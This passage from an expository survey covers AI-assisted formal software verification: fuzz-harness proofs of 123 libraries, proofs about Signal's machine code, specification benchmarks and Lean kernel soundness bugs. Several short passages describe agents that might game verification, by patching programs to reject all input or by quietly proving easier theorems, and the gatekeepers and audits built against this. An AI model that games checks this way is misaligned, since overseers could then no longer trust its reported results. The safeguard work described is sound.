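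More than 60 per cent of the Lean code was definitions. Lean could check theorems about them, but somebody still had to check that the definitions matched the paper. A year later, Aria used a much better model and needed no such help, but experts had already written the definitions and the statements of its lemmas. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent could have done the Galois researcher's job.

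### Reasoning without a proof checker

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses English descriptions instead of formal specifications. A language model describes each function's precondition and postcondition, then works through the code in small blocks, stating what should be true after each, in the style of Hoare's rules. If the result doesn't match the function's postcondition, the system reports a possible bug and tries to write a test that triggers it.

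The system bases its description of a function partly on how other functions use it, which matters when the function itself is wrong. For example, a C compiler that Claude Code had written contained a function for recognising the language's keywords. To save time, the function rejected any word that didn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it missed the keyword "nullptr". A description based only on the function's code repeated the mistake, but one based on its callers required the function to recognise every C keyword, which exposed the bug. The system confirmed the bug with a four-line C program.

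FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in systems that coding agents had written and their developers had already tested. The systems had up to 143,000 lines of code, and FM-Agent took no more than two days on each. It doesn't support concurrent code.

No proof checker verifies the model's reasoning. Tests filter out false alarms, but nothing catches bugs the model overlooks, so a clean report doesn't prove the code is correct. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of short functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6 per cent). At that rate, it would complete 50 independent steps without a mistake only about half the time. Verus, Rocq or Isabelle would reject a proof with even one such mistake.

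## Proofs about widely used compiled software (October and November 2026)

In October and November 2026, three groups published machine-checked proofs about compiled software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. Google DeepMind proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 proved how a program for x86 computers behaves from start to exit. Language models did much of the proving in all three projects. Signal and the 123 libraries had users long before anyone tried to prove anything about their machine code, whereas the teams behind seL4, CompCert and IronFleet wrote their code with a proof in mind.

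### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, but many have fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of more or less random inputs and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies at least one fuzz harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library. For a compression library, a simplified harness might look like this:

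```
test(data, size):
    packed := compress(data, size)
    copy := decompress(packed)
    if copy differs from data: abort
```

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the two companies used such harnesses in place of specifications. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, criticise the project, which they call OSS-Verify, but also explain how it works:

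1. **Compile.** A compiler turns the library and its harness into one self-contained program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it also inserts checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access or an operation that the language leaves undefined.
2. **State the theorem.** A tool combines this program with Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
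3. **Prove it.** Claude, working as an agent, writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. **Fix bugs.** If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem is that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, for every memory layout and every response from the operating system that the model allows. In a Hoare triple, the size limit would be the precondition and the normal exit the postcondition. The proof must also show that the program finishes, so it establishes total correctness.

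The theorem doesn't directly cover what the library should compute, but a harness can add such requirements by aborting when a result is wrong. The harness above aborts if decompression doesn't restore the original data. A harness for the summation loop could abort unless 2s = n(n−1), and a proof that it never crashes would then establish the loop's whole postcondition. Lim and colleagues report that many real harnesses contain such checks. If a harness ignores a function's result, the function could return nonsense and still pass.

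The meaning of "no memory error" depends partly on the inserted checks. AddressSanitizer, the usual tool for inserting them, surrounds each object in memory with a forbidden strip and stops the program when it tries to access one. An access that skips over the strip and lands in another valid object doesn't trigger the check, so a theorem that relies only on these checks doesn't rule out such an access.

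There are more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs smaller than 64 MB, so Dijkstra's argument about the multiplying circuit applies here too. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs, which run faster, so they are especially likely to miss bugs that need large ones. Suppose a library reserves 128 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculates the total in an unsigned 32-bit integer. When the input reaches 32 MB, the total is 2³², one more than the integer can hold, so it wraps around to 0 and the library writes to memory it never reserved. A fuzzer that tries inputs of a few kilobytes will never trigger this bug, but a proof for all inputs under 64 MB cannot succeed until someone fixes it. The project found bugs that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger.

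The limit matters for the same reason. If the library reserved 32 bytes per input byte, the overflow would begin at 128 MB and the theorem would not cover it. Anyone can raise the limit, but they would then have to generate and prove a new theorem.

### What fills the proofs

Claude proved these theorems for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in the 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs have about 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

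A typical program has about 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That makes about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Here is how the summation loop might look in RISC-V instructions, with n in the register a0:

```
      li   a1, 0          # s := 0
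      li   a2, 0          # i := 0
loop: bge  a2, a0, done   # leave if i >= n
      add  a1, a1, a2     # s := s + i
      addi a2, a2, 1      # i := i + 1
      j    loop
done:
```

The processor model defines each instruction as a change to the machine's registers, its memory and its program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. A proof has to follow these changes one by one. It still needs the same loop invariant, now stated in terms of the machine as 2·a1 = a2(a2−1) and a2 ≤ a0 whenever the program counter is at "loop". It also needs an upper limit on n, because the sum can become too large for a 64-bit register.

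In a real program, the invariant would have to include much that Dafny handles automatically, such as which registers and which parts of memory the loop doesn't change. One of those parts of memory holds the address to return to when the function ends, which attackers often try to overwrite.

The proof must also cover code that the library's developers didn't write. A self-contained program includes its own copy of the C standard library, which handles jobs such as reserving memory, and checks inserted by the compiler add more instructions. This extra code is presumably one reason the proofs are so long even for small libraries. Different programs often contain the same supporting code, so Lim and colleagues suggest reusing proofs of shared components and using fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per proof.

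Nobody needs to read these 600,000 lines, but people have to trust the harness, the wording of the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq kernel, which depends on the compiler that built it and the computer that runs it.

### Bugs found and patches made

OSS-Fuzz had already tested all the libraries, but Claude still found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove that the libraries had none. One, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others were logic errors. It isn't clear how many of these bugs could only have been found by attempting a proof. FM-Agent also found hundreds of bugs in other software without proving anything.

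A system such as DafnyPro can reject any answer that changes the program, but an agent that repairs bugs has to be allowed to change it. The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it reject every input at the start and exit. The project therefore penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logged the agent's patches for auditing. A proof that a patch changes the program's behaviour only on inputs that used to crash it would be good evidence that the patch really fixes the bug.

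If a library needed a patch, the theorem applies only to the patched version, so anyone who installs the original gets no guarantee until its maintainers accept the change. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes so others can check them.

It is also publishing specifications of programs that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are only the successes, so they don't give a success rate.

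OpenNET reports that, in addition to fuzz tests, the project had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. Conformance is a much stronger claim than the absence of crashes. In another experiment, a model wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and researchers used Verus on it.

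### A proof about one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification because its author wrote it to feed random bytes to a library efficiently. It typically makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about it covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. Its reading function works roughly like this:

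```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.size: return 0
    if len > h.size: len := h.size     // wrong
    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos := h.pos + len
    return len
```

The variable h.pos records how far earlier calls have read. The marked line should limit len to the number of bytes left, which is h.size − h.pos, but it uses the total size, h.size, instead. On the first call h.pos is 0, so the two are equal and the function works. Suppose the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 at a time. The first call reads bytes 0 to 39. On the second call, the requested 40 bytes are still under the limit of 64, so the function tries to read bytes 40 to 79 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

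The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Claude could prove that the theorem about this harness is true for every input, but any program that reads twice may still crash or leak the contents of neighbouring memory.

To fix this, Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which interpret the input bytes as a series of calls with arguments and make only the calls that the library's rules permit. A harness that called functions in random order would soon try to read from something it had already closed. The program could then crash because of the caller's mistake, even if the library were correct. A proof using a verification harness would cover every program that follows the rules. In the example, the proof attempt would fail on the second read.

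One language-model agent extracts the rules for these harnesses from the library's code and documentation. Another translates the rules about call order into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read before an open". The researchers checked harnesses for 29 libraries by hand and released them as challenges. They expect proofs about these harnesses to be harder, because the prover has to handle call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

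Because the example is invented, it shows that a proof can miss such a bug but not how often this happens in the 123 libraries. The objection is still hard to dismiss, because reading a file in pieces is so ordinary. A developer who sees "verified" next to a library's name will probably assume that the proof covers reading a file this way.

### Why work on machine code

Every proof is longer when it is about machine code, but it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. A compiler can introduce a bug into a correct program, and a proof about the C or Rust source wouldn't rule that bug out. The seL4 team and Leroy addressed this problem with separate proofs, which are unnecessary when the main proof is about the machine code.

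A proof about compiled code also needs no definition of the programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that one model of a processor works for programs from many compilers and languages, as well as for handwritten machine code. A processor instruction usually has one definite effect, whereas C leaves the effect of some operations undefined. In principle, COBOL programs could be verified this way even though COBOL lacks a definition, but someone would still have to model the processor of a bank's mainframe and state what the program should do.

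However, each theorem applies to only one particular file of instructions. If a developer recompiles the library with a newer compiler, the instructions and their addresses may change even though the source code hasn't, and the new file needs a new or repaired proof. People would find redoing this work by hand intolerable, which is probably why few teams worked at this level before. An agent that can write 600,000 lines about one harness can perhaps write them again, but the cost of a proof matters more when it has to be redone than when people can write it once and keep it.

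### Signal's encryption, down to the instructions

The designers of a messaging protocol can prove on paper that it is secure, but users depend on the code. If a program fails to delete an old key, for example, a thief may be able to read messages that the protocol was supposed to protect. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of Signal's protocol for the machine code of libsignal, the library that implements it.

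They proved properties of two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is a handshake in which two people agree on a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. It combines a conventional method with one that should withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys. It calculates each new key with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and from time to time it mixes in fresh random secrets from both people. The proofs establish four properties:

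- **Handshake secrecy:** only the two people learn the secret they agree on.
- **Authentication:** an attacker can't pass as one of them.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two people have exchanged fresh secrets that the thief didn't see.

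The researchers use two kinds of proof that are standard in cryptography. In a symbolic proof, they assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and check whether an attacker could still break the protocol by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can perform any efficient calculation. This proof shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, so the result still depends on that belief.

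AlphaProof Code divides the work among four components:

1. An agent writes the specifications in Lean, with guidance from people.
2. A formal model defines what the instructions of AArch64 do. This is the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use.
3. A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

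The gatekeeper prevents an agent from quietly proving an easier theorem, much as Aria did for the Iris lemmas. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total only as more than three million lines.

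*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news report written with the help of AI, adds that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1 per cent of the code. According to Schock, DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a checked proof that this version was insecure. Such a proof is much more useful than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which may only mean that the prover could not find a proof.

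Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Adopting miTLS would have meant rewriting applications, but Signal's developers can benefit from these proofs without replacing any code.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified a test program that uses libsignal to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover the parts of the library that this program doesn't use, or the rest of the app. The fuzz harnesses have a similar limitation, but the theorems about Signal are much stronger, since a program can easily leak a key without crashing.

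### Ordinary x86 programs

Few people run the 123 libraries in the form that Claude verified. Anthropic, quoted by Leip, says most people run them on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C standard library on Linux. Anthropic and Theorem instead used RISC-V and musl, a simpler library. In mid-September 2026, Zellic and V12 began work on a framework for x86 and glibc, using language models guided by experts. They released an early version on 30 October.

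The difference in difficulty shows up before a program has done anything. On x86, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches a C program's first function, "main", as musl does on RISC-V. It also picks a version of some functions to suit the processor. One of these is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text and which glibc needs during start-up:

| Version of strcmp | Instructions | Jumps | Return points |
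|---|---|---|---|
| musl, compiled for RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc, for the processor that Zellic used | 316 | 45 | 12 |

Both versions do the same job, but the glibc version uses special instructions that process many bytes at once. Any proof about a complete glibc program has to cover that version, even if the program itself never compares text.

Zellic and V12 proved such a theorem in Lean for a program that reserves memory, reads input and writes output. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program built with glibc. The theorem states that every run that reaches "main" ends in a specified way. It does not rule out the program crashing or getting stuck during start-up, but it limits what the program may write if that happens. A program that always crashed before "main" could therefore satisfy the part about how runs end.

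The theorem also assumes one specific processor model, a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The framework handles only single-threaded programs whose code is all in one file. It can't handle most Linux programs, because they load glibc from a separate file when they start.

### What people wrote and what agents wrote

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
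|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | AArch64 | x86 |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Where the specification came from | existing fuzz tests | an agent guided by people | experts and language models |
| Main result | no crashes or memory errors on inputs under 64 MB | four security properties | runs that reach "main" end as specified |
| Lines of proof | about 180 million | about 6.5 million | a smaller research preview |
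| Important omission | other ways of calling the libraries | the rest of libsignal | crashes during start-up |

In the two larger projects, agents wrote all or nearly all of the proof, in so much detail that the work would have been even more tedious for people than the seL4 proof was. This is good evidence that language models can do the tedious part of a proof, including for software that wasn't designed to be verified.

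The two projects are weaker evidence about specifications, because both chose targets for which much of the work of specifying them already existed. Maintainers had written the fuzz tests for another purpose, and cryptographers had spent years working out what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing a specification for each library and proved modest theorems about a great many programs. DeepMind proved stronger theorems about a single program, with much more human effort put into deciding what to prove.

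Leip argues that the human share will shrink as people verify more programs, since they can reuse a processor model and need to examine only the statements about each new program. That seems right for processor models, but the specifications can still be long. DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines, which include the AArch64 model, are about three times as long as seL4's C code.

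## What a checked proof leaves open (2025–2026)

After a machine checks a proof, people still have to check whether the specification expresses what they wanted, whether the formal model matches the program that will run, and whether they can trust the checker. The experts who verified seL4 wrote its specification themselves and spent years on the project. A language model can now write the specification, the formal model and the proof, possibly without anyone reading the first two.

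### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose someone wants a verified sorting function and requires only that the output be in order. Dafny accepts this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition is that no element is larger than a later one. An empty list has no elements to compare, so it counts as ordered. The obvious remedy is to add requirements, but it takes several attempts to add the right one. For the input 2, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 2:

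| Requirements, each added to those above | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| Every number in the input occurs in it | 1, 2, 2 |
| Each number occurs equally often in both | none |

The fourth version fails only for lists with repeated numbers, so trying it on 3, 1, 2 won't reveal the error. The last requirement, written in Dafny as multiset(b) == multiset(a), makes the three before it unnecessary.

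A precondition can go wrong by excluding inputs it should allow. A search method might need a list in strictly increasing order, and its author might write:

```
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The condition is missing the requirement that i comes before j. When i and j are equal, it requires a number to be smaller than itself, so only the empty list satisfies it. Any claim about nonempty lists can then be proved, even a false one. In Dafny, the mistake would come to light when other code called the method with a nonempty list, because the caller has to prove the precondition, but there is no such check on a theorem that nothing else uses.

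*The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus of the software verification company Runtime Verification, describes a language model making this kind of mistake. The model had been trained to translate mathematics into Lean, and researchers gave it a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the assumption can never hold, which makes the false step a valid theorem.

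### How often language models write a bad specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agents had to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. The researchers then tested each specification on examples, first using Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each one. If neither proof worked, they used an extended version of a Verus feature to turn the specification into ordinary Rust functions, which they ran on the example.

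Each problem had about 230 examples on average, divided into valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every example correctly.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
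| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three models with downloadable weights | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

The columns differ because some specifications accepted everything they should have, but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The ones that accept wrong outputs are dangerous because they could let a verifier approve an incorrect program.

The models could often solve problems that they failed to specify correctly. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it could write a correct Python program for 153. Serbanuta and colleagues' results with GPT-5.5 on VeriContest showed a similar gap between writing code and writing specifications. Newer models would probably do better on these problems, especially with more than the $2.50 and 75 minutes allowed for each.

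Asking a language model to review the specifications takes little effort, but the review misses many faults. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test, it approved 49 (26 per cent). A different model might have detected more faults, since this one was checking specifications it had just written.

A second study, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), had models write both the specification and the proof. It ran four systems, including adapted versions of AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, on 762 short Rust tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the resulting files that could be scored. The researchers then checked whether each specification was vacuous, whether it classified test cases correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

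Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted files passed all three checks, 53.5 per cent failed at least one, and the rest had checks that didn't finish. The failure rate overstates how many specifications were bad, because more than half of the failing files failed only because Verus couldn't prove an equivalence, which may still be true. The researchers had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity for about 24 per cent of the accepted files.

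One of the faulty specifications was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to belong to the collection. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

Only about 1.5 per cent of accepted files had a completely vacuous specification, meaning one with an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true. But these were much more common in one system, the adapted AutoVerus. With GPT-4o and worked examples in the prompt, AutoVerus got 77.0 per cent of its files accepted, while a rival called StarVerus got 73.4 per cent. Ranking the two by acceptance alone would favour AutoVerus, even though 12.6 per cent of its specifications had a postcondition that is always true, against 0.4 per cent for StarVerus.

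*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. The researchers asked six models for Rocq specifications of 164 simple Python functions. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 28 per cent passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1 per cent. To pass, a specification needed a machine-checked proof for every test case, and Gemini wrote those proofs. Given specifications that experts had written and reviewed, Gemini could complete the proofs for only 30 per cent. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether Gemini's specifications were worse than the experts', though 22 per cent of Gemini's didn't compile. Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided the problem of incomplete proofs, because they could run a specification on an example when Verus couldn't prove anything about it.

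### When the formal model doesn't match the program

Verus works directly on the program's source code. Many other proofs are about a formal model, which is a description of the program written in another language, such as Lean or TLA+. If the model leaves out something the program does, the proof doesn't cover it.

*SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well language models can describe real systems in TLA+. In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, its developers recall asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers agree on the order of changes by following a published protocol called Raft. Claude's formal model compiled, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but it had very little to do with Etcd's code because Claude had reproduced it from the appendix of the Raft paper. Proving a theorem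 about this model would have shown something about Raft, but would not have revealed any mistakes Etcd's programmers made in implementing it.

The benchmark now covers 11 systems, from a simple lock to distributed databases. To measure conformance, the developers record a real system as it runs and split the recording into steps, each made up of the state before an action, the action and the state after it. They then check whether the formal model allows each step. The latest language models scored close to 100 per cent for syntax but averaged about 46 per cent for conformance. They averaged 41 per cent on a test of whether the formal model had the safety and progress properties the system should have.

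Two mistakes in Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, show what a low score can mean. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The formal model added each new vote to a set without removing the old one. If a server changed its vote, both votes stayed in the set and could produce a majority that the real system would never count.

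The second mistake concerned messages from a later election round. A real server that receives such a message first advances its own round number and then processes the message. The formal model allowed a server to process a message only if the message's round was no later than its own. A server in round 1 could therefore never react to a message from round 2, although real servers do so in every election. Proving that such a message causes no harm would be easy, because the server in the model never processes it.

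The same researchers have since built Specula, an agent that reads the system's code and selects what to model. They report that it gets full marks for conformance on all the current tasks. The low averages seem to describe language models that answer directly, and agents do much better. Full marks mean only that the formal model agrees with the recorded steps. One recording of a lock from the Asterinas operating system contained no requests of a particular kind, so the test couldn't detect any mistake in how the formal model treated them.

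### Translation by rule or by language model

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically when the theorem is supposed to be about the code. A mechanical translator has a fixed rule for each construct of the programming language, so researchers can prove each rule correct and combine the results into a proof for all programs, as Leroy did for CompCert. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a language model's translations.

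Mechanical translators and language models also make different kinds of mistakes. In Rust, −7 divided by 2 is −3, because Rust rounds towards zero, while integer division in Lean gives −4. A mechanical translator with the wrong rule gets every such division wrong, and correcting the rule fixes them all. A language model may translate the division correctly in one function and incorrectly in the next, so someone has to check every function. SWE-Proof has this weakness, since the agent writes its fix twice and other language models judge whether the two versions match.

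Differential fuzzing, which takes less work, runs the program and the formal model on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It would probably find the division error quickly, because the results differ whenever a negative odd number is divided by 2. It requires an executable formal model and, like other testing, can't show that the program and model always agree.

Mechanical translation isn't always suitable, because a description of a protocol should leave out most of the code's details to stay simple enough to reason about. Someone then has to show separately that the code follows the protocol, and Tolmach and Klaus say people tend to skip this step when language models write the formal model. Someone also has to decide what to assume about the program's environment. For a queue shared by several threads, this includes whether a request for memory can fail and which operations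 no other thread can interrupt.

The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries largely avoid the translation problem because they start from the processor instructions, but they still depend on a correct model of the processor.

An unfaithful formal model can still help find bugs, because a programmer can check any suspected bug against the real code. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and got 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. But if the formalization reveals no bugs, the programmer can conclude little until someone has compared the formal model with the code. Runtime Verification has a commercial interest in this point because it sells this kind of expertise, but the results from SysMoBench support it.

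### Testing a specification

A specification is a condition on inputs and outputs, so people can try it on examples much as they would test a program. A search for the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, for instance, should return position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires the position to contain a 20 also accepts 3, so checking it against that wrong output exposes the error. Testing with this list would also expose a precondition that requires strictly increasing numbers, because it would reject a valid input.

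Wang and colleagues measured how many faults such tests catch. They copied specifications that were provably equivalent to the reference and made one small change to each copy, such as deleting a condition or replacing n > 0 with n ≥ 0. They kept a changed copy only if the program still verified against it.

| Effect of the change | Changed copies | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | 394 | 391 |
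| Precondition admits more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition permits more outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition permits fewer outputs | 72 | 0 |

The tests missed every change in the last row because the program meets the stricter requirement, so none of its outputs can contradict it. Such a specification may reject a different correct program, but it can't accept a wrong one. The third row is more worrying because the tests missed about a fifth of the weakened postconditions. The tests miss many faults because one bad example breaks several rules at once. In one task, deleting the condition N > 0 changed no test result because every invalid input in the tests also had a list of the wrong length.

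Testers can also generate the examples automatically. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) used property-based testing, which checks a condition on many generated inputs, and found that 10 per cent of the specifications in leading Lean benchmarks required too little of the program.

Another method is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the proof breaks. If the sorting method's only postcondition is that the output is in order, one can replace the whole algorithm with code that returns an empty list and still get a proof, which shows that the specification doesn't require the method to sort its input. But a proof may also survive because the change was harmless. In the summation loop, replacing "while i < n" with "while i ≠ n" doesn't affect the result when n is at least 0, so a good specification should accept both. A broken proof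 isn't conclusive either. The verifier may reject the damaged program only because an invariant written for the original no longer fits.

Yang and colleagues used damaged programs differently, to produce ten wrong outputs for each function that a specification should reject. These eliminated none of the specifications that passed every test with correct outputs. The hacks in Verus-SpecGym eliminated many, perhaps because contestants choose inputs that break nearly correct programs, while a random change to a simple function usually produces an obvious error. The Codeforces problems are also harder, which leaves more room for subtle mistakes.

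One can also prove consequences of a specification that are easier to judge than the specification itself. The seL4 team did this on a large scale when it proved integrity and confidentiality from the kernel's specification. For a sorting method, one might try to prove that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, or that the output is as long as the input. Both proofs fail if the specification requires only that the output be sorted. Similar proofs fail for the Dafny guide's weak specification of absolute value.

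This method gives a false pass if the precondition is impossible, because every consequence is then provable. The person testing the specification should therefore also prove that at least one ordinary input satisfies the precondition.

*IronSpec* (2024) combined automatic sanity checks, proofs about how a specification treats chosen examples, and small changes to the specification itself. These methods found ten bugs in the specifications of six real codebases that people had already verified, so careful experts also write faulty specifications.

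### What people still have to read

None of these tests can show that a specification is complete, so someone has to read it. In Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a researcher at the cryptography company Succinct describes what reading the specification took for VEIL, a method of adding privacy to a type of cryptographic proof. The VEIL paper contained about 30 pages of arguments that no outsider had reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean.

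The proofs needed little human attention because Lean rejected the wrong ones. Most of the work went into the definitions and statements, which people revised over dozens of rounds. Dalal says that someone may have to check a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. The project took only one to two times as long as writing the paper, while formalizing a paper by hand often takes ten times as long. The project also showed that the paper was wrong about one protocol, which had a slightly weaker form of privacy than claimed.

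Some of Claude's mistakes were hard to see. It repeatedly reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", which can change what a statement means. For example, "every lock has a key that opens it" does not mean that one key opens every lock. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, so a theorem about them would be too weak. Dalal's team found most of these problems only after building a page that showed each English statement beside its Lean version. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and using the language model only for proofs.

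Statements in mathematics can be much longer. The Xena Project's article on checking Lean proofs, discussed below, mentions a statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a statement of the classification of finite simple groups that needs about 5,600. DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on 26,000 trusted lines, including the processor model.

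Reading a specification doesn't always reveal its errors either. Wang and colleagues used warning signs to select 61 of their 762 reference specifications for review and found probable defects in 36. Most of these omitted a needed guarantee. One specification, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven specifications written by five language models all included this requirement, and the original evaluation had counted them as different from the reference. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the 11 were equivalent to it. When specifications from several language models agree with each other but differ from a human's, the human's is worth rechecking, though the models might all have made the same mistake.

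### Faults in the checker

In 2026, people found several bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. The kernel is the small core program that checks every step of a proof, and accepting a false statement would make it possible to prove anything.

The best-known kernel bug came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean accepted the proof, which AI had helped to produce, because it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. By their own account, which a forum user quotes in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix within an hour.

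A few days earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that let users prove a false statement, two in the kernel and one in the software that runs it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models.

One defence is to check the proof again with a second kernel written by different people, which makes a false proof harder to construct but doesn't rule it out. This helped with the July bug, which an independent checker called nanoda didn't share. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar showed that one file could exploit the bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the September bugs.

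According to the September release notes, all three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so someone who writes an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger them. The risk is greater when the proof comes from an agent that gets credit for every accepted theorem. Users can also recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, which is much easier than reviewing them by hand. Users of Dafny and Verus, meanwhile, rely on Z3's half a million lines of code.

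Some false proofs rely on errors outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof. They used a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction.

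The proof was easy to expose because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list contained Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

### Checking a proof that a machine wrote

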